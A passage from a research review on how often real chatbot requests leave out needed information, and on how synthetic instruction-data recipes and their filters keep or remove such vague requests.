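*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), by the same three researchers, followed this up with about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users. Most users settled on a few expressions within a handful of conversations and used them for very different tasks. Wordings from a user's early conversations were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. Users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 went back to trying new expressions, so these habits could change. The logs can't show that early choices cause later ones, since people may already have a stable personal style when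 they start.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found even less change among 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by only 6–10% over a user's history. The change across the whole population was about three times as large and came from new users who wrote differently from earlier ones. Differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large and were visible from the start.

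These results limit how far the shift towards context generalises, but they don't contradict it, because sentence length is a poor measure of whether someone has added context such as a CV. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's most active users, and that WildChat also contains many automated prompts built from templates. The move from bare requests to fuller ones may therefore be typical of very active users, while most people keep phrasing requests much as they did at first.

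### Form and missing information

Indirect form and missing information vary separately, so the amount of expression in a request doesn't show whether it contains what the chatbot needs. The amount of context is a poor guide too. "Write a haiku about rain" has no context and hardly needs any, while a request for a cover letter with a CV attached has plenty of context but doesn't identify the job. The four-part division in *Show or Tell?* labels the CV as context but has no label for the missing job advert.

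Šekrst and Karlić come closer to measuring omission, because they recorded whether a prompt names the action the user wants. Among opening prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 67.6% in 2023 to 55.4% in 2025. They suggest that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. But a model can often infer the missing action, since a user who pastes in broken code probably wants it fixed. "Write a cover letter" counts as explicit because it names the action, even though it omits the job and the applicant's background.

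Some direct evidence suggests that people can change their style without changing how much they say. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots, using a language model to score each on a five-point scale. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. Informativeness and clarity differed by about half a percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Customers chatting about an order or an account may have an obvious set of facts to give, so the result might not hold for open-ended tasks like writing. The researchers also didn't randomly assign customers to a person or a chatbot.

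Comparisons of synthetic data with real use therefore need to count indirect requests and underspecified requests separately. A synthetic set with few "Could you..." requests may accurately reflect how people write to chatbots, and adding many more could make it less realistic. Even if indirect requests were equally common in a log and a synthetic set, the log could still contain a far larger share of requests that leave out something the chatbot needs.

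## How common are incomplete requests in real conversation logs?

Published estimates of how many chatbot requests are incomplete range from about 18%, when researchers count only requests that lack something essential, to more than 75%, when they count every request that requires the chatbot to guess. Much of the spread comes from this difference in definitions. Users in the logs also often have to correct the chatbot or repeat themselves, which is a less direct sign of the problem.

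### Requests that lack something essential

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, drew 600 requests at random from OpenAssistant Conversations, the dataset that volunteers wrote. They used only English requests of at least three words. GPT-4 then gave each request one of three labels:

- **Critical:** one or more important factors are missing or unknown, and it is difficult to give a high-quality response without them.
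- **Minor:** less important factors are missing or unknown, but a high-quality response is still possible.
- **Sufficient:** the request specifies all the important factors.

GPT-4 labelled more than 23% of the requests critical. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of over 25%, but the difference is within the sampling error of about three percentage points either way. In one critical request, the user asks for parking near 72nd Street without naming the city. In another, the user says only that a friend barely talks to them any more. This request is also a hint, since the user never says what kind of help they want.

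The researchers checked GPT-4's labelling on 1,200 requests built from templates. Each asked for a film, a gift or a house plant and revealed some or all of four preferences. A request that revealed at most one preference counted as critical. GPT-4 recognised about 28 of the 202 critical requests, or 14%, and wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 998 as critical.

Those error rates cannot also hold for the OpenAssistant requests, because a labeller with those rates would flag at most 14% of any sample as critical, and GPT-4 flagged 23%. The check therefore doesn't show whether 23% is too high or too low. The cut-off for "critical" is also debatable, because a request that gives only a film genre counts as critical, although a chatbot could offer useful suggestions.

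Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, got a similar figure from different requests. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models. GPT-4o sorted the queries into five types, and a query could belong to more than one:

| Type | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | essential information is missing | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.3% |
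| Ambiguous | the query has several interpretations | "What is a transformer?" | 1.9% |
| Subjective | the answer depends on opinions or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.7% |
| Open-ended | many detailed responses are possible | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | the query needs a specific, concise answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.5% |

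About 70% of these queries came from Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's model-comparison site. The rest came from AlpacaEval, MTBench, ExpertQA and KIWI, so the 18.3% figure comes from a mix of test material rather than a single log.

By these labels, ambiguity is about a tenth as common as missing information. Counting ambiguous queries as incomplete would raise the share from 18.3% to at most 20.1%, so the disagreement over whether ambiguity is a kind of underspecification matters little for this sample. GPT-4o may have missed some ambiguous queries, though, since a labeller can easily overlook a second reading after finding one.

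The 23% and 18% figures use similar standards and give the best available estimate of how often requests have a serious gap. They are not fully independent, because both labellers were OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes.

### Requests that leave the chatbot guessing

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports a much higher figure. GPT-4o classified more than 75% of 500 WildChat queries as underspecified. Its instructions defined an underspecified query as one that "lacks the detail required to give a concrete answer", and a correctly specified query as one that the chatbot could answer concretely without guessing the user's intent.

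Under Kirsten and colleagues' wording, a query is underspecified if the chatbot has to guess a missing detail. This standard is far stricter than Herlihy and colleagues' critical label, which doesn't apply when the omission is recoverable, meaning the chatbot can guess the detail and still respond well.

The sample is also biased towards a high figure. The researchers kept only non-toxic English queries of 15 to 100 characters that were sent to GPT-4 models and ended with a question mark. These filters exclude requests such as "Write a cover letter" and almost every request with a pasted document. A hundred characters is fewer than 20 ordinary words, which leaves little room for background. The published criteria also don't limit the sample to opening messages, so it may include follow-ups such as "What about in winter?" that were clear in context.

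The 75% applies to short questions, not to WildChat as a whole. Two of the researchers hand-checked other labels in the paper and found them reliable, but that check did not cover the WildChat queries.

Kirsten and colleagues focused mainly on how many valid answers a question has. GPT-4o judged that 288 of the 500 queries had several valid answers and another 89 had infinitely many, together 75%. They treat this as separate from underspecification, so "Write a poem about AI" counts as correctly specified even though countless poems would satisfy it. Malaviya and colleagues instead place open-ended queries on a scale of underspecification. The 75% and 76% therefore measure different properties, even though they are close.

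### Four kinds of gap

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* sorts underspecified questions by what is left undetermined:

- **A necessary component:** "What's the capital?" doesn't say of which country.
- **A word or reference:** "the Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team.
- **A perspective or level of detail:** a question about when the First World War broke out could concern the political or the military start.
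- **A standard or preference:** a request for the best smartwatches doesn't say what makes a watch good.

A request that leaves out the relevant country is missing information, while one that mentions "the Giants" is ambiguous because the name could refer to more than one team. A request that doesn't state a standard for judging the answer fits neither category neatly, because the user may not have one in mind. Someone who asks for the best smartwatch may have a preference they don't notice until they see the prices.

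The taxonomy grew out of a master's thesis by the same first author. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025) gives an example of a chatbot that lacks the background people would share. When Huang asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, "When did we become a unified country?", the model interpreted "we" as the United States.

The paper that introduced the taxonomy also used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to classify 3,824 questions from four question-answering benchmarks. The model marked 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, with the other two benchmarks in between. Its prompt included neither the taxonomy nor a definition of "underspecified", so these shares reflect how the model interpreted the term. On 150 questions with expert-checked labels, it was right 77% of the time.

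Some of the flagged questions look difficult rather than incomplete. One question in FRAMES asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a certain composer's father. Qwen3-4B marked it as underspecified because the cause of death is contested, although the person who wrote the question had left nothing out. Quiz and benchmark questions also have different authors and purposes from chatbot requests, so these shares are a poor guide to how often real requests are incomplete.

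### One request under different definitions

Suppose a user types "Can you recommend a good book about ancient Rome?" The gap is minor by Herlihy and colleagues' wording, because a chatbot can suggest a well-regarded introduction without asking how much the user has already read, although knowing would help. The request is subjective and open-ended under Malaviya and colleagues' types, but not incomplete. It is underspecified under Kirsten and colleagues' definition, because the chatbot has to guess what kind of book the user wants. One of their examples of underspecification is "Recommend me a good book". It is also underspecified in the four-part taxonomy, because the user doesn't say what makes a book good.

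| Study | Sample | Labeller | Share with a gap | Does the Rome request count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herlihy and colleagues | 600 OpenAssistant requests | GPT-4 | over 23% (critical) | no |
| Malaviya and colleagues | 3,580 test queries | GPT-4o | 18% (incomplete) | no |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 500 short WildChat questions | GPT-4o | over 75% | yes |
| *Who is the richest club in the championship?* | 3,824 benchmark questions | Qwen3-4B | 16–53% | yes |

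Even with the wording fixed, labellers have to decide which factors are important. GPT-4 gave the critical label to a request for good science and technology YouTube channels that the user had probably not heard of. The request about Rome is similar, so GPT-4 might have labelled it critical too.

The four samples differ in who wrote the requests, how the researchers filtered them, which model labelled them and what standard it applied, so a comparison between any two rows mixes all of these differences. Malaviya and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they also used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each of the same 3,580 queries needed further context. All three models labelled 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it. The share of queries counted as incomplete is therefore 18% if essential information must be missing, 53% if all three models must agree that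 more context is needed, and 76% if being open-ended is enough.

### How missing context changes judges' verdicts

Developers often compare chatbots by asking people or other models which of two responses is better. If the request is incomplete, the judges have to guess what the user wanted. Malaviya and colleagues used the 1,881 queries that needed context to test how much this matters. They had language models write follow-up questions and possible answers for each query. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question was whether the user had hypertension.

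The judges compared responses under three conditions: with no context, with context for the judges only, and with context for both the judges and the models that wrote the responses. The table shows how often each of two models won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | People preferred GPT-4o | People preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges preferred GPT-4o | Model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash |
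|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Judges and responding models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The model judges switched to preferring GPT-4o once they had the context, even though the responding models did not have it. Human judges switched only when the responding models had the context too, so their reversal probably reflects how well GPT-4o adapted its responses rather than a changed view of generic responses. The human figures come from only 100 queries per condition, excluding those on which the judges reached no majority.

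Context also made judges agree more often, by 3 to 11 percentage points for models and 3 to 9 for people. All the increases for model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for human judges was. Judges also relied less on style and other surface features to explain their choices.

When a request lacks context, a chatbot's default assumptions suit some users better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default responses as more relevant to Western users, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with Gemini's (0.28 to 0.65). If the pattern is real, leaving out the same information could be harmless for one user but a problem for another.

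### Leaving things out with the full text at hand

A labeller who sees only a request has to guess what the user left out. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by giving people a complete task and checking how much of it they pass on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites one such test, in which people who reproduced fully specified instructions through a chat interface gave the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

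It credits the 34% figure to Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*. They gave participants questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and had them work out the answers by chatting with one of two models. The study covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. Its abstract doesn't mention the 34% and focuses on how accurately people and models answered together.

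The participants were thus trying to answer a question, which differs slightly from reproducing an instruction. Someone who solves half of a physics problem alone and asks the chatbot only about the other half has withheld part of the text, but may have made a complete request. We therefore can't count all of the other 66% of cases as underspecified requests. On the other hand, participants could have copied the full wording, while ordinary users have to put their own situation into words, so they may well leave out more.

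### Repairs and restarts

A user who leaves out something important often discovers it from the response and has to try again. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in WildChat and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well on a small sample. The labels included repair, which corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), and reformulation, which puts the same request in other words.

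On average across the two chatbot logs, 18% of user turns were repairs and 5% were reformulations. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, 3% were repairs and 4% were reformulations. Users corrected chatbots about six times as often as human assistants, but restated their requests only slightly more often.

The tasks account for some of this gap. MultiWOZ participants followed written goals, such as booking a restaurant, that involve only a few details, like the time and the number of people. Chatbot users also ask for essays and code, which leave more room for misunderstanding whether a person or a chatbot is helping. Shaikh and colleagues warn that such differences make direct comparison difficult.

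Some users abandon the conversation and start again. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or restating a request from the previous 30 minutes. The paper describes this as higher than the rate of repair within conversations, which seems to conflict with the 18% it reports for that rate. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of turns. WildChat's automated prompts may inflate the restart rate, because someone who runs one template on several texts in a row could be counted as repeatedly starting over.

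Users were more likely to correct or restate something in the turn right after they had done so than at the start of a conversation. The probability was 30% compared with 12% in WildChat, and 32% compared with 8% in Bing Chat.

A repair can follow a complete request, because the chatbot may have misread a clear instruction or added material that nobody asked for. In one of the paper's examples of a repair, a user tells the chatbot to give "just" the story. Many incomplete requests also never lead to a repair, because the user accepts a mediocre response or gives up.

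Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict from a user's message, without the chatbot's response, whether the user's next turn would show a problem, seek clarification or build on the response. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The request alone was a weak predictor for this model, though a better model might predict more from the same messages. This suggests that the repair rate is better evidence of how often conversations go wrong than of how often users leave something out.

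### Whom the logs represent

Herlihy, Kirsten and Shaikh's teams all limited their samples to English. Each source also attracts particular people:

- **WildChat** users were mostly developers and others connected to IT. Experienced users may include more context than average, but people who know that strangers will read their messages may hold back personal details.
- **Chatbot Arena** visitors come to compare models. Some of their queries are tests, such as riddles, to which they already know the answer.
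- **OpenAssistant** volunteers often had no real situation to describe or leave out. Herlihy and colleagues expect novices to omit more than these volunteers, many of whom had experience with prompting.

Heavy users can also dominate a log. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this in WildChat by sampling one conversation per user, but Kirsten and colleagues list no such step in their published criteria.

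These sources are also a few years old, and none of the counts covers requests to coding agents. Chatbots have since gained access to more information about the user's situation. As Huang points out, ChatGPT can draw on the date, an approximate location and memories of earlier chats, none of which a labeller sees.

AI companies can study all their users, not only people who volunteer their conversations. The Bing Chat log, for example, comes from a service with millions of users. Repairs and restatements cluster there much as they do in WildChat, so the pattern isn't limited to people who shared their transcripts in exchange for free access.

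Other company studies record what people ask for. Huang cites an Anthropic report on one million conversations with Claude, in which the ten largest task categories all involved seeking technical help or knowledge in professional fields. A breakdown by task doesn't show how many requests are incomplete, but it can help correct a skewed sample. Suppose 10% of coding requests and 40% of all others are incomplete. The overall rate would be 22% in a log where 60% of requests are for coding, but 37% on a service where 10% are. To make this correction with real data, researchers would need a separate rate for each kind of task, which none of the counts above provides.

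## How are synthetic instructions made, and where do vague requests drop out?

Most recipes for synthetic instruction data favour complete, explicit requests. Researchers tell the writing model to add constraints or make each request answerable on its own, and many then discard requests that look unclear or too easy. But none of the main recipes removes every underspecified request, and some do little to prevent them. Many training sets also include requests that real people wrote.

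### Growing a set from seed tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, usually six from the seeds and two that the model had written earlier, under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". They used the original GPT-3, without instruction tuning, so it continued the list as a pattern rather than following the request. The prompt included no request for detail or clarity.

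Many instructions refer to material they don't include, such as the seed task "Select the oldest person from the list." In the next step, a second prompt had GPT-3 work out what input each instruction needed and invent it. A request that lacked a list or an article therefore usually had one by the time it reached the training set.

This step doesn't supply the user's circumstances. About 44% of the 82,439 finished examples have no separate input that could add details missing from the instruction. In one, the user wants to move to a new apartment soon, finds them all expensive and asks for advice without naming a city or a budget. The answer suggests finding a cheaper apartment or negotiating with the landlord. Wang and colleagues list this example as valid.

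Sometimes GPT-3 put invented material in its answer when it belonged in the input. One instruction is to find out an author's attitude towards working part-time, but it comes with no text. GPT-3 wrote the missing paragraph as part of its answer and then described the author's attitude. The researchers marked the input as invalid. Training on this pair would teach a model to make up text that the user forgot to attach.

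One of the researchers reviewed 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task. One that failed was "The house on fire! go!", which names no task, though a person would understand it as an urgent call for help. The review only measured quality, so it did not remove such requests from the data.

Alpaca's makers replaced the bare list with explicit rules. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reproduces the whole prompt, which asked an OpenAI model for 20 tasks at a time. Four of its rules affect vague or indirect requests:

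- **Form:** an instruction is an imperative or a question, one or two sentences long.
- **Feasibility:** a language model can complete the task, so there are no requests for pictures or reminders.
- **Input:** any input contains realistic data and no simple placeholders.
- **Output:** the response is appropriate and under 100 words.

The rule on form excludes statements, fragments and pasted text without an instruction. Together these made up as much as 36% of the 2025 ChatGPT prompts that Šekrst and Karlić labelled, although some of those statements were probably answers to the chatbot's questions. The feasibility rule arguably excludes any request that a model can't fulfil without asking for more information.

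Other features of the prompt leave room for omissions. One or two sentences can't hold much background, and no rule requires a request to be complete. Each prompt also contained three seed tasks as examples. One that Willison shows asks for a film to watch at the weekend and a reason for the choice, but doesn't mention the user's tastes. The sample answer recommends *The Shawshank Redemption*, so in this case the writing model was given an underspecified request and a confident guess to imitate.

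The method was cheap, and in a blind comparison in Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the resulting model beat the OpenAI model that had generated its training data by 90 wins to 89. Other researchers soon reused the prompt. *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) reprints it, and *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) contains nearly the same wording.

### Rewriting requests to make them harder

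*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method that takes existing requests and makes them more difficult. Its developers thought that people write too few hard requests. They put Alpaca's 52,000 instructions through four rounds of rewriting with ChatGPT, and in each round they picked one of six prompts at random for every request:

- add a constraint
- deepen the question
- replace general concepts with specific ones
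- require more steps of reasoning
- add data in a format such as XML
- write a new, rarer request of similar length and difficulty

The prompt for adding a constraint contains instructions for ChatGPT to make the request "a bit harder" for AI systems and to add only 10 to 20 words. Adding a constraint and replacing general concepts both make a request more specific. The chance of drawing at least one of these two prompts in four rounds is 1 − (4/6)⁴, or about 80%.

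A request can become more specific without becoming more complete. *TaCIE* (2024) gives the example of a user who has to pick up a child and wants a polite 20-word text message asking a supervisor for permission to leave. Some of GPT-4's rewrites fail because they only substitute fancier words or repeat the existing requirements. The successful rewrite requires exactly 20 words and names something else to include, but it still omits when the user has to leave, which the supervisor would probably want to know. Likewise, "Write a confident cover letter in under 200 words" adds two constraints to "Write a cover letter" but still omits the job.

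Evol-Instruct then discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds no information to the original. Requests can therefore gain detail each round, but a rewrite that only removes detail should be discarded. Evol-Instruct also discards a rewrite if the response to it contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which the developers took as a sign that the model was struggling. This rule would also discard a request that the model answered with a polite clarifying question, such as "Sorry, which job is this for?"

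These rules apply only to rewrites. When a rewrite fails, the previous version goes back into the pool for another attempt. The final set of 250,000 instructions combines the successful rewrites with the originals, so about a fifth of it is Alpaca's short requests, unedited.

### Inventing someone to ask

Another approach gives the writing model a role. In UltraChat, one model plays the user and another plays the assistant. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method uses things that have Wikipedia entries to widen the range of topics, and the conversations average about three exchanges. In later exchanges, the model playing the user can write short requests like "What about the cost?" because the earlier messages supply the context. But an encyclopedia topic doesn't give that model a personal situation, so it has few circumstances to leave unstated.

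In persona-based generation, the writing model gets a short description of a person, such as "a nurse who coaches a football team", and writes a request that this person might make. This should make requests more varied. How complete they are depends on how the model uses the description. It can leave the nurse's job unstated because the nurse would take it for granted, or it can write "As a nurse who coaches a football team, I need...".

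Zhu and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea to make SynthQuestions, a set of one million synthetic requests. They gave Meta's Llama 3 a web document and had it take these steps:

1. Imagine a scene in which a particular user, with a particular motive, would turn from the document to an AI assistant.
2. List the skills and knowledge that the user's request would call for, the kind of output wanted, and any details needed from the document.
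3. Write the request.

The prompt asks for a request that is "self-contained and answerable without additional resources", and requires the model to copy in any passages the assistant will need. The request should also be complex enough to challenge the most capable AI. The recipe thus creates the kind of situation that real users often leave unstated, then requires the model to state it.

In one example, the document is about children's health and the invented user is a health-conscious parent. The parent asks for a personalised plan for a 10-year-old who spends most of the day playing video games, and specifies that it should include a daily routine, dietary advice, enjoyable physical activities and step-by-step instructions for carrying it out. A real parent might well type a one-line request and see what came back before adding any of these details.

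The instruction to be self-contained doesn't always work. Another example begins with a page advertising a cleaning service and invents a relative who is looking after an elderly person. The request is for a cleaning package that meets the person's "specific needs" and stays within their budget, along with a cost-benefit analysis. It is explicit about the output but leaves out much of the information a good answer depends on, such as what the needs and budget are and what the company's basic package includes.

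### Completing an empty user turn

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, had Llama 3 write user messages without giving it a task. Chat models receive each message between fixed markers that show who is speaking. The researchers sent Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued the text with a plausible user message. They then sent that message back as an ordinary request and recorded the response. Repeating this produced three million message-response pairs from a smaller Llama 3 model and one million from a larger one.

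This stage uses no seed tasks and no rules, so nothing pushes the model towards complete requests. One of the paper's sample queries, "What material should I use to build a nest?", omits what animal the nest is for. More than half of the larger model's requests are for information, so many may be short questions like this one.

Magpie's output depends on the requests in the model's training data, and Meta hasn't released Llama 3's instruction data. If those requests were mostly tidy, Magpie would probably produce tidy requests too. Xu and colleagues report that the method works even with models whose developers computed the training loss only on responses. They suggest that these models still have an implicit memory of the requests in their training data, but leave the question to future research.

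The researchers produced a second user message by appending the opening marker again after the first response. The smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role, so they added an instruction to write as the user.

A request's completeness starts to matter when developers filter the results. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 rate the "input quality" of each request, defined as its clarity, specificity and coherence, from "very poor" to "excellent". They published seven filter settings, of which at least four require a rating of "good" or better. Developers can skip this step by using the raw data, but the researchers gave them a reason to filter. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, a model trained on 300,000 filtered pairs scored 18.9, against 16.7 for one trained on the full million unfiltered pairs.

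### How a filter changes the mix

The effect of a filter on vague requests depends on how often it passes them compared with complete ones. Take an invented example in which 40% of 1,000 candidate requests are underspecified. The filter passes 25% of the underspecified requests and 80% of the others:

| | Underspecified | Complete | Underspecified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 400 | 600 | 40% |
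| After the filter | 100 | 480 | 17% |

In general, if s is the original share of underspecified requests, a the rate at which they pass and b the rate at which complete requests pass, then

new share = s·a ÷ (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

A second filter with the same pass rates would reduce the share to about 6%. But a filter that passed only 4% of each kind of request would leave the share at 40%, because only the ratio of a to b matters. Developers tend to publish the total number of requests that passed, which doesn't reveal this ratio.

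SynthQuestions illustrates why the total can mislead. Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3 give each request one point for each of seven criteria, which they adapted from those of Arena Hard:

- **Specificity:** it asks for a specific output.
- **Domain knowledge:** it covers one or more specific fields.
- **Complexity:** it has several components, variables or levels of reasoning.
- **Problem-solving:** the AI has to solve a problem actively.
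- **Creativity:** the task calls for some creativity.
- **Technical accuracy:** the response has to be technically accurate.
- **Real-world application:** it relates to a practical use.

They discarded requests that scored below 3. They chose that cut-off because they considered specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy the basic requirements, and found that requests failing these tend to be "unclear or ambiguous". However, a request can pass without meeting all three, because any three points are enough.

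The rule of discarding requests that scored below 3 removed only about 0.8% of those generated, while 45% got the full 7 points. Even if 10% of the candidates were underspecified and every discarded request was one of them, the underspecified share would fall only to 9.3%. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring requests on each topic, which may have had a larger effect. Still, most candidates had high scores before any filtering, so the instructions to the writing model probably shaped the set more than the cut-off did.

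The criteria also measure difficulty better than completeness. "Why does my Python program crash?", sent with no code attached, could easily score 4 or more because it asks for a specific output, belongs to a specific field, poses a problem and requires technical accuracy. Yet nobody can answer it properly without the code. "Write a poem about autumn" needs no further information, but it might earn points only for specificity and creativity, and so fail.

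The same scoring had a far greater effect on requests from real people. Zhu and colleagues began with 1.92 million conversations from seven collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and the machine-written UltraChat. Cleaning left 690,000 opening requests, and they kept only the 29,000 (about 4%) that scored all 7 points. A plain "Write a cover letter" cannot score all 7, because it involves little complexity or technical accuracy. The remaining requests then served as examples for the model that wrote SynthQuestions, so the examples it had of how people ask were among the most demanding in the pool.

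### Duplicates and weak answers

Developers can also remove vague requests without judging their clarity at all. Short requests resemble one another more than detailed ones do, so a rule against near-duplicates tends to affect them more. Wang and colleagues admitted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. In its common form, with L as the length of that series and m and n as the lengths of the texts,

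similarity = 2L ÷ (m + n).

Suppose the pool already contains "Write a cover letter for a nurse". The request "Write a cover letter" shares four words with it, giving a similarity of 8/11, or 0.73, so the rule would reject it. If the existing request were "Write a cover letter for a nurse with ten years of experience", the similarity would be 8/16, or 0.5, and the rule would accept the short request. The similarity is the same whichever request comes first, so once the pool contains a bare request for a cover letter, the rule would reject most others like it but accept many detailed ones.

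Real requests go through similar cleaning. Zhu and colleagues grouped requests with similar meanings and kept one from each group, along with every request that resembled no other. Thousands of people may ask a chatbot for a cover letter in almost the same words, and this step can reduce their requests to a single example. A request full of unusual details is more likely to be kept. The resulting dataset is more varied, as the researchers intended, but it no longer shows how common bare requests are.

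Filtering pairs by their responses can also remove vague requests. *CodecLM* (2024) describes AlpaGasus, which uses ChatGPT to rate responses and keeps the pairs with high ratings. A vague request often gets a bland or mistaken answer, and a low rating for that answer removes the request too. Six of the seven Magpie settings keep the pairs with the longest responses. A reply that only asks a clarifying question is usually short, so these settings would tend to drop it and may therefore remove the best examples of how to handle underspecified requests.

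### What recent recipes say about ambiguity

Several recent prompts for generating instructions treat ambiguity as a fault. *EIFBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of very complex requests, generates constraints with a prompt that says they should not be ambiguous or unclear. Each part of a task gets 5 to 10 constraints from a list of 24 types, such as tone, target audience and output format. *EIFBENCH* tests models rather than training them, and a fair test needs clear constraints. But such tests also reward training on explicit requests.

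Automatic checking creates a similar incentive. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) contains a prompt for generating 50 instructions about the format of a response that a short Python program can check. Its examples of instructions to avoid include a request to work a famous quotation smoothly into the answer. A program can easily check a 100-word limit, but not whether a response respected a condition the user never mentioned.

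*UNSPECIFIC* (2026) takes explicitness much further, with exactly 39 constraints for each writing task. One of its prompts has a model replace constraints that seem easy or generic with harder, more specific ones. Another has it replace every constraint that an existing draft already meets. Users often leave out conditions that a writer would meet without being told. Replacing those conditions leaves demands that nobody could be expected to guess.

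At least one recent recipe instead starts from the view that the usual synthetic questions don't match how users behave. In *DeepThink*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined questions that people put to an assistant on an advertising platform. They found that users typically open with a brief question and then ask for details, and they describe the questions as vague and incomplete.

To get closer to it, they showed GPT-4 Turbo 15 real questions and had it write new ones in the same style from the platform's documents. Two copies of the model then continued each conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant. The assistant suggested follow-up questions, and the user could pick one, ask something else or stop. The opening questions were short, but questions in the finished set were almost twice as long on average, about as long as those from Evol-Instruct.

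*DeepThink* also revises each answer using the rest of the conversation, so the reply to a vague opening question can include details the user asked for only later. A model trained on these pairs learns to anticipate what a user probably wants to know. This helps when most users want the same things, but the model gets no practice asking about facts that differ between users, such as an advertiser's budget.

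### Real requests in training data

Even if a synthetic set contains few vague requests, a model trained on it may still be trained on many from other sources, because developers commonly combine synthetic data with requests from real users. Most of Feuer and Hegde's training mixture came from WildChat, for instance, and Ai2's 2024 Tülu 3 mixture contains both WildChat and persona-based requests.

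Companies with popular products already have requests from real users. Willison quotes OpenAI's account of how it first tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, in which paid labellers wrote example responses to prompts customers had submitted. Those customers wanted something done, so their prompts could include the omissions and hints they normally used.

It is hard to know how much of this survives in current models because, as Xu and colleagues point out, companies usually keep their instruction data private even when they release the model. The share of real requests in a mixture also sets only an upper limit on how many vague requests they contribute. If a developer selects real requests as strictly as Zhu and colleagues did, those requests can make up half the mixture and still include few like "Write a cover letter".

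## How do synthetic prompts differ from real ones?

Synthetic prompts tend to be tidier than the ones people type, with fewer sentence fragments. They aren't reliably longer, though, and human readers can find them just as realistic. No published study appears to have applied the same label for missing information, ambiguity, hidden constraints or indirect form to both a conversation log and a synthetic instruction set, so the most direct evidence on whether synthetic data underrepresents such requests is missing.

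### Length, vocabulary and tasks

The first large comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, covered properties that are easy to measure. Zhao and colleagues counted the tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) in user messages from six datasets. Alpaca's machine-written requests averaged 20 tokens, compared with 70 for messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat. The standard deviation in WildChat was 1,609, more than five times the average, so a minority of very long messages must account for much of the difference. Many of those probably contain pasted documents or code, and the typical WildChat message is likely to be much shorter than the average.

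The researchers also trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 on the opening prompts from each dataset and tested how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Alpaca's prompts almost as well as the best copy did. Real users therefore write requests like Alpaca's, but the test doesn't show how often.

Vocabulary doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of data either. In Zhu and colleagues' table of lexical diversity scores, WildChat scored highest at 86.6, but LMSYS-Chat-1M scored 59.9, below the machine-written Alpaca (64.1) and UltraChat (73.9). These scores seem to cover responses as well as requests, so they are an imprecise measure of how the requests differ.

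In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the topic and task of 94,145 pieces of users' ShareGPT conversations, then compared the results with 2,911 research datasets on Hugging Face. More than two thirds of the research datasets were for question answering or text classification, whereas almost all the ShareGPT requests called for free-form writing. Advice, design and planning each made up 2.5–3% of the ShareGPT requests, but researchers had rarely built datasets for them.

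Those research datasets are mostly benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia and news, so this was not a test of synthetic instructions. The ShareGPT examples do show how widely real requests vary in completeness. One user planning a road trip gives the dates, the cities, the maximum hours of driving per day and the type of car. Another only hints at a request by telling the chatbot that they need money but can't cope with working at their father's pub.

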